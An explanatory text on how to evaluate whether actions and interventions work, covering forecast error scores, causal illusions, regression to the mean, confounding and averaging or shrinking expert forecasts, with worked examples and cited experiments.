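Two scores measure the size of the errors. If *f* is the forecast and *m* the measured effect, the mean absolute error is the average of |f − m|, and the mean squared error is the average of (f − m)². The official's mean absolute error is 36/5 = 7.2 points, and the mean squared error is 302/5 = 60.4. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the error on the bus passes alone accounts for nearly half of the squared error.

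Neither score shows whether the errors follow a pattern. To find out, researchers plot measured effects against predicted ones and fit a straight line. Its slope is the calibration slope:

slope = Σ(f − f̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ and m̄ are the averages. Here it is 78/148.8, or about 0.52, so for each extra point the official predicted, the measured effect rose by only about half a point. A well-calibrated judge has a slope of 1, but a slope of 1 isn't enough. Someone who added ten points to every true effect would also have one, so the average forecast has to match the average result too.

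The official can identify the best intervention but can't reliably predict how much it will achieve. If the district can afford only one intervention, bus passes are the right choice. But if the district requires bus passes to raise attendance by at least 15 points, the official's forecast will lead it to waste money on them.

Halving each of the official's forecasts leaves the ranking unchanged and cuts the mean squared error from 60.4 to 4.4. But it is easy to find a good correction after seeing the results, so the district would need to test this one on new interventions before relying on it.

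### Allowing for noise in the measurements

Even an official who knew every true effect would not get a perfect score, because trials measure effects with error. By chance, one group may contain a few more pupils who were going to have a bad winter anyway. The standard error (SE) is roughly how far such chance differences are likely to move an estimate from the true effect.

If the noise has nothing to do with the forecast, the squared error is on average the squared distance between the forecast and the true effect, plus SE². Vivalt therefore subtracts the noise:

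adjusted mean squared error = average of [(f − m)² − SE²].

Suppose the standard error in each of the five trials is 2 points, so SE² is 4. Subtracting this from the official's mean squared error lowers it from 60.4 to 56.4, which is still very large. With the halved forecasts, the same subtraction lowers it from 4.4 to 0.4, so noise could explain nearly all of the error left after halving.

The correction works only on average. The halved forecast for breakfasts is 5 and the measured effect is 6, so the adjusted squared error is 1 − 4 = −3, even though a real squared error can't be negative. Over a handful of trials, the adjusted score can be far too low or too high. Subtracting SE also doesn't work for absolute errors, because noise sometimes moves a result towards the forecast and sometimes away from it.

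Noise in a study's results can noticeably raise a forecaster's measured error. Vivalt asked AI language models to forecast the results of economics studies from the researchers' published plans. For the newest model, on the questions with known standard errors, correcting for this noise lowered the mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so more than a third of the model's apparent error came from noise in the studies.

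Noise also affects measurements of direction and rank. With a standard error of 2, a measured effect of −1 is compatible with prizes helping a little, and results of 6 and 5 are poor evidence that breakfasts work better than home visits. So the official may have judged all five directions and the whole order correctly. Larger trials would help, although halving the standard error usually takes about four times as many participants.

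### What a judge has to beat

A score means little without a benchmark, which is the score someone could get without knowing anything about the particular case. One benchmark is the score from predicting zero every time. Another is the score from always predicting the average effect found in the past, which is 3 points in this example.

| Forecast | Directions right | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
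|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| The official, halved | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Always zero | None given | Undefined | 4.4 | 26 |
| Always the past average | 4 of 5 | Undefined | 3.0 | 11 |

The district would have estimated the sizes of the effects more accurately by assuming that nothing works than by believing the official. The official got the direction right for four of the five interventions, but this doesn't show skill, because anyone who says "it helps" every time gets the same score. However, neither of these simple rules can be used to rank the interventions, and the official ranks them well.

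The past average is usually harder to beat than a forecast of zero effect, since the interventions people test tend to help at least a little. The average must have been available when the judge made the forecast. But Vivalt's version uses the other studies in the same sample, including some whose results weren't out yet, which Vivalt notes may give the benchmark an advantage.

### Choosing the questions

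Researchers can make people's judgement look reliable or unreliable by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose people are always right about whether an umbrella helps in the rain, but right only 20% of the time about the Monty Hall problem. On a test with 90 umbrella questions and 10 Monty Hall questions, they would score 92%. With the proportions reversed, they would score 28%. Psychologists study the Monty Hall problem because people get it wrong, so we can learn little from those failures about how often people are wrong in general.

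A judge's rank correlation also depends on how widely the effects vary. Interventions with effects of 1, 10 and 30 points are easy to rank, but ones with effects of 4, 4.2 and 4.5 points are nearly impossible to rank. The same judge could therefore have a high rank correlation on the first set and a low one on the second.

In Vivalt's results, one older model had a mean squared error of 0.0398 on 36 papers, less than half the 0.0856 from always predicting zero. Without the four papers that came out in January, the model's error was almost the same, at 0.0397, but the error from predicting zero fell to 0.0541. The model's advantage over predicting zero therefore shrank from 54% to 27%.

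Some questions are also never scored. Vivalt's process produced 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 entered the main analysis, mostly because no result matched the others closely enough. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and acknowledges that these may be the easiest to forecast. A council's forecasts about a vague proposal may therefore be less accurate.

### Finding errors without knowing the truth

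Researchers can sometimes show that people's judgements are wrong before anyone knows the right answer. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 researchers and practitioners to predict the results of three unfinished trials in Africa. Some answered on a sliding scale, which ran from −0.5 to 0.5 SD for one randomly chosen group and from −1 to 1 SD for another. The average forecast was 0.12 SD on the narrow scale and 0.21 SD on the wide one.

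The cash transfer in Burkina Faso has the same true average effect whichever slider people use to estimate it, so at least one group's average must be wrong by 0.045 SD or more, half the gap between the two averages. Only one person using the narrow scale chose its maximum, so the gap didn't arise simply because the scale cut off higher answers. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the scale as a hint about plausible answers. This would be sensible if the researchers had chosen the scale to fit the expected results, but they assigned it at random.

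This kind of test can reveal error but can't show that people are accurate, because people who aren't swayed by irrelevant details can still all be wrong in the same way. DellaVigna and colleagues also varied the example people saw before answering, and whether they answered in standard deviations or in ordinary units. Neither changed the average answer much.

People checking their own judgement should write down a numerical prediction before the result is known, along with what they would have predicted from past averages alone. They should then score whether they ranked the actions correctly if they are choosing between them, or how close they came to the size of the effect if they are deciding whether an action is worth the resources it takes. One trial is too noisy to show whether they judge well, so they should keep a record of every forecast, including the ones that turn out wrong.

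## Judging from what happened when the action was tried

Most people who wonder whether a remedy works have no randomised trial to consult, so they go by what happened when they or people they know tried it. They can learn from this experience whether an action promotes a goal only if they also know what happens without the action.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose 150 people have colds. Of these, 100 take a herbal remedy, and 80 of them recover within a week. The other 50 take nothing, and 40 recover within a week.

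| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | *a* = 80 | *b* = 20 |
| Took nothing | *c* = 40 | *d* = 10 |

The table gives the remedy's contingency:

contingency = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 80/100 − 40/50 = 0.

If the two groups were equally ill to begin with, this suggests the remedy did nothing. But it looks effective to someone who counts recoveries, because twice as many people recovered with it as without it, and to someone who hears only from people who took it, because four out of five of them got better.

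The contingency is the figure to use when deciding whether to act, because an action is worth taking if its contingency multiplied by the value of the outcome is at least as large as its cost (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*). If a remedy raises the chance of a quick recovery by 0.1, and a quick recovery is worth £200 to the patient, the remedy is worth buying for up to £20.

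The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power. For an action that makes an outcome more likely, it is

causal power = contingency / (1 − chance of the outcome without the action).

Causal power is the chance that the action brings about the outcome in a case where nothing else would, assuming that it works independently of the other causes. Suppose one remedy raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90%, and another raises it from 20% to 60%. Their contingencies (the increases in recovery rate) are 0.1 and 0.4, but both have a causal power of 0.5, because each cures half of the people who would otherwise have stayed ill.

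The two measures are equal if the outcome never happens without the action. Otherwise, a helpful action's causal power is larger than its contingency. If everyone recovers anyway, nobody can calculate a remedy's causal power, because no patients needed it to recover. Causal power helps predict what will happen to a different group of patients. If half of them would recover untreated, either remedy should cure half of the rest, so 75% would recover in total.

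When psychologists ask people to rate how strongly something causes an outcome, the answers often depend on how common the outcome is without the cause, as estimates of causal power do. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the questions are often vague, so this may not be a mistake. They add that it is still unclear whether people also use causal power to decide what to do. A patient who used it to value the remedy with a contingency of 0.1 would pay up to £100 for something worth £20.

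### Seeing an effect where there is none

Causal power and contingency are both zero for the cold remedy, so anyone who concludes from the table that it works is wrong by either measure. Participants in many psychology experiments have made this mistake.

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a green light. On each of 40 rounds, a student chose whether to press a button and then saw whether the light came on. In some versions, pressing the button made no difference. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that the students were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect.

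Alloy and Abramson also reported that depressed students judged their control accurately, while the others overestimated theirs when the light came on often or when they wanted it to come on. This led to the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser". Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a 2022 study of 246 online workers and 134 students. The researchers, who had registered their plans in advance, found no link between depression and how accurately people judged their control. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, a critic replied that they had repeated only one of the four original experiments, and the one with the weakest results. The dispute is only about whether depressed people avoid overestimating their control.

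Doctors make this mistake too. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. The physicians chose whether to give each patient a new drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. They also saw labels, supposedly from an AI system, that classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well or badly for everyone.

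Vinas and colleagues ran the experiment once with a drug that worked and once with a useless one. With the working drug, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. With the useless drug, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The correct ratings were 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one.

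| Drug | Patients' label | Share treated | Correct rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 50 | 69.5 |
| Working (105 physicians) | Less sensitive | 56% | 50 | 51.0 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 0 | 67.6 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | Less sensitive | 37% | 0 | 47.2 |

The physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the one that more than tripled the recovery rate. Treated patients recovered equally often with both drugs, and the tests differed only in how often untreated patients recovered. The physicians therefore seem to have judged the drugs mainly by what happened to the patients they treated. The comparison is rough because different physicians tested each drug. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification system may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar,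 although the patients' recoveries should have made the physicians doubt the system.

Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it higher. The correlation was 0.57 for patients labelled less sensitive and 0.23 for those labelled highly sensitive. Perhaps physicians who believed in the drug used it more. But using the drug often also makes it harder to discover that it is useless. Suppose a physician has 30 patients, and 70% would recover with or without the drug. If the physician treats 15 of them, the estimated difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients has a standard error of about 0.17. Treating 27 leaves only three untreated patients for comparison and raises the standard error to about 0.28. The physician also sees about 19 treated patients recover instead of 10 or 11, which makes the drug look more effective.

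How often people use a remedy can also influence comparisons between two remedies. Barberia, Blanco and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2020) told people how often patients recovered with each of two fictitious remedies. People rated the remedy that patients had received more often as more effective.

A frequent outcome and a frequent action both increase *a*, the number of cases in which the two occur together. People seem to give these cases too much weight. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which participants more prone to seeing an effect that wasn't there tended to give more weight to how often the outcome followed the supposed cause than to how often the outcome happened without it.

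According to *Causal illusions in the classroom*, researchers have also found the outcome-density effect when people saw one case a day for 24 days, rather than dozens in a few minutes, and when the action actually made the outcome less likely. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people who only watch make the mistake too, and see about as strong an effect as those who act. The researchers distinguish this mistake from cases such as rolling dice, where people know they can't affect the result but still behave as if they could.

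### How much of this is a mistake

The rating scale causes some of the error. On a scale from 0 to 100, nobody can report that a drug does harm, so every mistake about a useless drug is an overestimate. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* argues that such scales exaggerate the illusion. A physician who had no idea whether the drug worked might have chosen 50, which is close to the average of 47.2 for patients labelled less sensitive. The average of 67.6 is harder to explain this way.

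People judge more accurately when an action has a real effect. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that they reliably distinguish causes that produce an outcome from causes that prevent it, and that their ratings usually rise with the strength of the effect. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024), Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe had people play a game in which their points sometimes changed because of what they did and sometimes regardless of it. Players could tell which had happened about 80% of the time. When they were wrong, they tended to think they had caused the change, especially if they had gained points.

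People can also underestimate real effects. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which many people thought effects were only about a quarter of their true size. In another, which used quantities that could vary continuously instead of being either present or absent, people's estimates were about right on average. Overestimates and underestimates could both come from a habit of giving every action a moderate rating, which overrates useless actions and underrates powerful ones.

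Even a sensible person with limited evidence would make some overestimates. Suppose someone initially expects half of all patients to recover, with or without the cold remedy, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten observed patients. After seeing the 150 people with colds, they would estimate the chance of recovery as (80 + 5)/(100 + 10) = 0.77 with the remedy and (40 + 5)/(50 + 10) = 0.75 without it. The remedy looks slightly better because more people took it than didn't, and the additional evidence moves the estimate further from one half.

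Ambuehl and colleagues describe a similar argument by Gershman and Cikara, which can explain why someone might think a useless remedy helps. But it explains only a small overestimate in the example of a physician who treated 23 of 30 patients and saw 70% of each group recover. The same calculation then gives a contingency of about 0.06, far below a rating of 67.6 out of 100.

People may also suspect that the untreated patients differed from the treated ones. In *Illusory or normative?*, participants who saw patients recover without a medicine suggested that these patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness. If so, the medicine could be helping even though treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. This is often true outside the laboratory, where people with mild symptoms are less likely to take anything. But this suspicion can't fully explain the illusion. Barreiro et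 al. told participants that patients had been assigned to treatment at random, which should have removed the suspicion, and the illusion was no weaker.

A physician may also have a good reason not to look for untreated cases. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 70%, withholding it from two patients means one fewer recovery on average. A physician who believes this may reasonably treat almost everyone and learn less about the drug as a result. However, they shouldn't then take a long series of recoveries as strong evidence that the drug works.

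### Getting better anyway

People can also misjudge an action when they do compare what happened before and after it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described flight instructors who had noticed that a trainee's next landing was usually worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth one and better after harsh criticism of a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism helps trainees and praise harms them.

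The same pattern would appear if the instructors said nothing. A landing depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a gust of wind, and an exceptionally smooth landing usually takes some good luck that won't be repeated. Suppose luck alone decided how good each landing was, through the roll of a die, and the instructors praised every six and criticised every one. The next roll would average 3.5, so scores would fall by 2.5 points on average after praise and rise by 2.5 points on average after criticism.

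Real landings also depend on skill, so the change is smaller. If scores vary equally from one landing to the next and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

expected next score = average + r × (this score − average),

where *r* is the correlation between successive scores. If *r* is 0.4, a landing 20 points below average is followed by one that is, on average, only 8 points below. That is an improvement of 12 points before the instructor has said a word. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

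It also makes remedies look effective. People with back pain are most likely to try something new when the pain is worst, and pain that comes and goes will usually be milder a week later. To judge the remedy, they need to compare bad days on which they took it with equally bad days on which they didn't. An ordinary week isn't a useful comparison because it doesn't start with unusual pain. The flight instructors could make the same kind of comparison by tossing a coin after each rough landing to decide whether to criticise it.

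### Who takes the remedy

A comparison can also mislead when something else, such as the severity of an illness, influences both whether people take a remedy and whether they recover. This is called confounding. In the following invented example, people with severe symptoms are much more likely to take the remedy.

| | Recovered with the remedy | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
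| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All cases | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The contingency is 0.1 both among people with mild symptoms and among people with severe symptoms, but it is −0.14 overall. The remedy appears harmful overall only because most of the people who took it had severe symptoms. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

If severity is the only relevant difference between the people who took the remedy and those who didn't, one can estimate the recovery rate for all 200 with and without it. With 100 mild and 100 severe cases, 70% would recover if everyone took the remedy and 60% if nobody did. The remedy therefore helps, but someone who remembered every case perfectly and didn't know how ill people had been would conclude that it harms.

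Dividing people into groups isn't always right, however. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only people with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit, because it would leave out the change that prevents the strokes. The groups should be based on things that could have influenced whether people took the drug, such as their blood pressure beforehand, and not on things the drug changes.

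Mistaking a symptom for a cause can also keep people from learning. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an imaginary dieter who takes a supplement that hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease. The dieter thinks the symptom causes the disease. When the dieter seldom takes the supplement, the symptom and the disease usually occur together, so they conclude that the supplement helps and take more. When they take it all the time, the symptom no longer appears with the disease, so they conclude that the supplement is useless and take less. In theory, the dieter keeps taking it some of the time indefinitely. In an experiment based on this example, people's beliefs did not fit the theory's predictions, so the theory may not describe how people reason.

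### Acting to produce a good sign

People sometimes try to produce a sign of a good outcome even though producing the sign doesn't cause the outcome. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer and healthier life. Some students heard that people with the healthier heart can tolerate more cold after exercise, and others heard that they can tolerate less.

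The students then exercised and put their arms back in the water. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that most of them held out for a longer or shorter time than before, whichever they believed was good news. According to the Stanford University News Service, most denied trying to change their times. The few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis.

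The students didn't have to believe that holding an arm in cold water would improve their hearts. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people sometimes choose an action for the good news it brings as well as for its consequences. But the result could reassure the students only if they treated it as uninfluenced by them. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students believed both that they had tried to change the result and that they hadn't. The philosopher Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that many of them tried, but sees no need to assume that they believed, at any level, that they were trying.

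Quattrone and Tversky also had 315 students each read one of two theories about which voters decide an election, then asked whether they would vote. Students who read one of the theories could imagine that if they voted, like-minded people would too. These students were more likely to say they would vote, although one student's vote had the same effect on the election under both theories.

Other researchers have since found similar behaviour. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought this would be a sign of good skin in the future, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. The same happened when people searched for hidden pictures in a task that was supposedly a sign of self-control. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people do this when a situation is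 vague enough for them to see their own choice as something that merely happened.

People can also misread a success they produced artificially. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, some people could look at the answers while taking a test. They then overestimated their scores on the next two tests, even though they had seen that the second test came without answers. Their predictions became roughly accurate only for the fourth test. Someone who sleeps more, drinks less and starts taking a supplement in the same week could make a similar mistake by giving the supplement all the credit for feeling better.

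### What students believe about studying

Studying is a good test of learning from experience, because students have years of practice and plenty of exam results. Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, compared what students expected to remember with what they did remember. Forty students, in four groups, learned 40 Swahili words with their English translations by alternately studying the list and being tested on it. The groups differed in what happened to a word once a student had recalled it correctly. At the end of the session, the students predicted how many words they would remember a week later.

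| After a student first recalled a word | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| More study and more tests | 52% | About 80% |
| More tests only | 51% | About 80% |
| More study only | 55% | 36% |
| Neither | 51% | 33% |

Continued testing more than doubled how much the students remembered, while further study of words they already knew made almost no difference. The students' predictions were not far off on average, since the four groups together remembered a little over half of the words. But those who had continued testing didn't expect to remember more than the others, so the students didn't seem to know which method worked.

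The students also had little opportunity to find out which method worked better, because each used only one. Almost everyone in every group could recall all 40 words by the end of the session, so the methods seemed equally successful at the time. The difference appeared only a week later, after the students had made their predictions.

*The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning* repeated the experiment and got the same result. In a follow-up experiment, each student used all of the methods, which controlled for how far apart the repetitions of a word were. Both further study and further testing helped, so the finding that further study is useless doesn't hold in general. The students were also more aware of how much each method helped.

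People can try two methods and still misjudge which one worked better. In a 2008 experiment, Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork asked people to learn the styles of 12 painters. They saw some painters' works grouped together and others' mixed with works by different artists. They were better at recognising new paintings by the artists they had studied in the mixed order. But when asked afterwards, most thought that seeing each artist's paintings together had helped at least as much.

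One likely reason is that seeing similar paintings together makes learning feel easy. People notice what one artist's paintings have in common, but get less practice at telling that artist from the others, which the test required. Students who judge a method by how well a study session goes are measuring an early result rather than their goal, so they may wrongly expect a method that helps during the session to help in the exam.

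Anyone judging an action by experience should therefore look for cases where nobody took it, and fill in all four cells of the table before deciding whether it helps. Training can encourage this. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes earlier lessons meant to reduce causal illusions. In a later task, students who took them gave a useless drug to fewer patients and were less likely to think it worked. They still recognised a drug that did work.

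If it is safe to skip an action sometimes, a person can do so on purpose to see what happens without it. Someone who wants to know whether a herbal tea relieves their headaches could toss a coin at the start of each headache, drink the tea only on heads, and write down how they feel two hours later. A student could test themselves on half of a word list, reread the other half, and check a week later which words they remember. Stopping heart medicine for such a test could be dangerous, so someone who takes it can instead look for a trial in which other people went without it.

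## Predicting whether an action will work

People often have to decide whether to take an action before anyone has tried it. A charity that wants more villagers vaccinated may be able to afford either cash incentives or a health campaign, and have no experience with either in those villages. It has to predict which would work better and whether the effect would be worth the cost. Researchers can measure how accurate such predictions are by collecting them before a trial's results are known, then comparing them with the results.

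### A hundred projects

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe their studies and invite others to predict the results. Surveys on the site have asked about cash grants to small businesses in Iraq, tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea and campaigns to increase voter turnout. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results.

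DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people overestimated the treatment effects on average. But the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, so interventions that people expected to have larger effects generally did. A charity could use such forecasts to decide which programme to try first, as long as it didn't promise donors an effect as large as the forecast.

Overestimating an action's effect can also lead researchers to run a trial too small to detect it reliably. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(effect size)², so researchers who expect an effect of 0.2 SD when the true effect is 0.1 SD will recruit only about a quarter of the people they need.

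Academics forecast more accurately than other people, although DellaVigna and Vivalt called the difference slight in the first version of their paper. Expertise in the study's field didn't help. A panel of motivated regular forecasters did better than the platform's other users, but the platform recruited more than 90 academic researchers to the panel, so some of its advantage may come from who joined. People who made repeated forecasts didn't do better in general, which suggests that practice alone is not enough to improve accuracy.

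People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In a post about the paper, Vivalt (2025) says this differs from most earlier research and attributes it to overconfident forecasters. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies, so a forecaster's track record is a better reason to trust them than their confidence.

These 66 projects aren't a random sample of the things people try, because researchers chose to post them and a third of the original hundred had no results to compare with the forecasts. Most of the questions were about social science, so the findings may not apply to predictions about medicines or machines.

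### What experts know that others don't

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) looked more closely at who forecasts well. Nearly 10,000 online workers did the same simple task, each under one of 18 conditions. Some conditions offered more money for a better score, and others used motives such as comparison with other workers. The instructions differed by about a paragraph. Each condition had around 550 workers, enough to measure the average scores precisely.

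In one study, 208 academic experts were given the average scores in three of 18 conditions and predicted the average scores in the other 15. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed by 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

In several of the 15 conditions, most of the experts were more accurate than the group's average forecast. But an expert who did better on one condition tended to lose that advantage on others, so hardly anyone beat the average over all 15.

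None of the usual signs of expertise was associated with greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Experts who had written a paper on the motive in question were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and PhD students did at least as well as the experts. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse.

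Experts predicted the scores more accurately than people without training in economics. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, MBA students clearly less accurate and online workers much less accurate. But the experts were no better at ranking the conditions. In every group, the average person's ranking correlated at about 0.4 with the true ranking. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the correlation rose to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers.

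The online workers predicted scores less accurately than the experts mainly because they misjudged how well people would do overall. A forecaster who puts every score 300 points too high makes large errors but still ranks the incentives correctly. An employer who only wanted to know which incentive works best could therefore have asked online workers, but one who needed to know whether the improvement would cover the incentive's cost would have done better to ask the experts.

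This was one short task, and the forecasters knew three of the results before they started. People forecasting the effects of a new policy may not have results from anything so similar. When such results exist, it makes sense to show them to forecasters first.

### Losing to a simple rule

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no better than those of simple rules and statistical models, and were often worse. One of the rules was that "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings hold up when someone repeats the experiment.

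This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that average forecasts are informative. The school official's estimates of the effect sizes were also less accurate than a forecast of zero, but the official still ranked the attendance schemes almost correctly.

However, this only partly defends the scientists, because they also failed to beat linear models, which can rank interventions. A funder with a model based on past results should therefore be reluctant to overrule it when one expert disagrees.

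### Seeing the options side by side

Some of the overestimation may come from how researchers ask the question. Forecasters usually see every version of an intervention, whereas the people it affects usually experience only one. Imas, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*, tested whether this matters by paying online workers to find pictures of exotic flowers. Each worker could submit up to 30 links and earned either 2 or 10 cents per link, without knowing about the other rate.

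The better-paid workers submitted 2.6 more links on average. Forecasters who knew about both rates expected a difference of 8.4 links, more than three times the actual difference. Among forecasters who each knew about only one rate, the average predictions for the two rates differed by 1.9 links, which was much closer.

The predictions differed mostly at the low rate. People who knew about both rates predicted 14.2 links at 2 cents and 22.7 at 10 cents, while those who knew about only one predicted 18.9 and 20.8. Knowing about the 10-cent rate apparently made 2 cents look like a worse deal, but the workers did not have that comparison to discourage them.

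In a second experiment, Imas and colleagues asked people acting as managers to choose the most profitable of three wages. Most chose a wage that was too high, as one would expect if they also overestimated how much harder people work for more money. In a third experiment, which used the task from DellaVigna and Pope's study, people again predicted larger differences when they saw the options together.

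Imas and colleagues suggest that this could explain Bowen's finding that scientists overestimate the effects of interventions. It probably explains some of the overestimation, since researchers nearly always show forecasters all the options. But Imas and colleagues' own forecasters were ordinary online participants, so we don't yet know how much scientists would improve if they saw one option at a time.

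This complicates the advice to state a claim as "this rather than that". The charity still needs to compare cash incentives with a health campaign, but it may get a better answer by estimating the vaccination rate under each separately. A manager who knows both options can't forget one, but they can ask one colleague to estimate the rate with cash incentives and another to estimate it with a campaign, without telling either colleague about the other option.

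Another way to avoid an inflated estimate is to imagine how the effect varies between people before guessing its average, as Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*. For example, a text message that reminds patients of an appointment can't help those who would have come anyway or those who have decided not to come. If 10% of patients would otherwise forget, and the message works on half of those, it raises attendance by 5 percentage points. Someone who pictures only a forgetful patient could easily guess 30 percentage points.

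### Why averaging helps

Suppose five people at a clinic predict how much reminders will raise attendance. Their forecasts are 2, 6, 8, 11 and 13 percentage points, and a trial later finds an increase of 4 points. The individual forecasts are off by 4.8 points on average, while the average forecast of 8 is off by 4.

Squaring the errors shows where the improvement comes from:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts.

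In this example, 30.8 = 16 + 14.8. The variance can't be negative, so by this measure the average forecast is always at least as good as a forecaster picked at random. Averaging helps more when the forecasters disagree more.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Four of the five expected too much, so their average is still twice the true effect. Averaging the forecasts of the 208 experts in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment should have removed nearly all the errors peculiar to individuals, so the remaining 5% error was probably mostly shared.

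Averaging a handful of forecasts brings much of the benefit. DellaVigna and Pope found a large improvement with just five experts. But the experts should make their forecasts separately. If the most senior person at the clinic announces "about 13" before the others have written anything down, the others may just copy that forecast.

### Why shrinking helps

People who keep a record of their forecasts can correct for the errors they share. Suppose the clinic staff have made forecasts for 20 earlier programmes. These forecasts averaged 7 points, while the measured effects averaged only 3, and the calibration slope was 0.5. The staff can then correct a new forecast as follows:

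corrected forecast = average past effect + slope × (new forecast − average past forecast).

For the reminders, this gives 3 + 0.5 × (8 − 7) = 3.5, which is much closer to the true effect of 4. Comparing the new forecast with the staff's usual 7 corrects for their general optimism, and halving the difference corrects for their tendency to exaggerate how much programmes differ. Moving the forecast halfway from 8 to the past average of 3 would give 5.5, which still includes some of their optimism.

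Shrinking a forecast improves accuracy on average because exceptional programmes are rare, but it underestimates the exceptional ones. If the reminders had raised attendance by 12 points, the corrected forecast would have missed by 8.5 points and the original by 4.

Even forecasters who don't tend towards optimism should usually move their forecasts closer to the average. This is another case of regression to the mean. An unusually high forecast is partly error, so the actual result is less extreme on average.

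How much to shrink depends on how much error the forecast contains. Suppose the true effects of programmes vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a variance of 9. Each person's forecast is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is a variance of 36. The best slope for the average of *n* people's forecasts is then

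slope = 9 / (9 + 36/n).

| People asked | Best slope | Mean squared error before shrinking | Mean squared error after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Predicting the past average every time would have a mean squared error of 9. One person's forecast has four times that error if the clinic takes it literally, but slightly less than 9 if the clinic shrinks it toward the past average. So experts can predict less accurately than a simple rule, as Bowen's did, and still know something useful. The average of 20 forecasts needs little shrinking, because most of the individual errors cancel out.

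Real forecasters are less independent than this. Colleagues read the same articles and remember the same successes, so asking 20 of them may help only a little more than asking five.

### Whose forecasts should count most

A plain average gives good and bad forecasters equal weight. Suppose one person's errors have a variance of 4, another's have a variance of 16, and the errors are independent and average zero. The plain average of their forecasts has an error variance of (4 + 16)/4 = 5, which is worse than the first person's forecast alone. Weighting each forecast in proportion to 1/variance, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, reduces the variance to 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 16 = 3.2, so including the weaker forecaster now improves the result.

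Picking out the best forecasters works only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope found that it does, especially for non-experts. They compared each person's accuracy in predicting one simple pay condition with their accuracy in predicting the others. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on the first were about 30 points more accurate on the rest. Among experts the difference was only 9 points, so there was less to gain from picking out the best of them.

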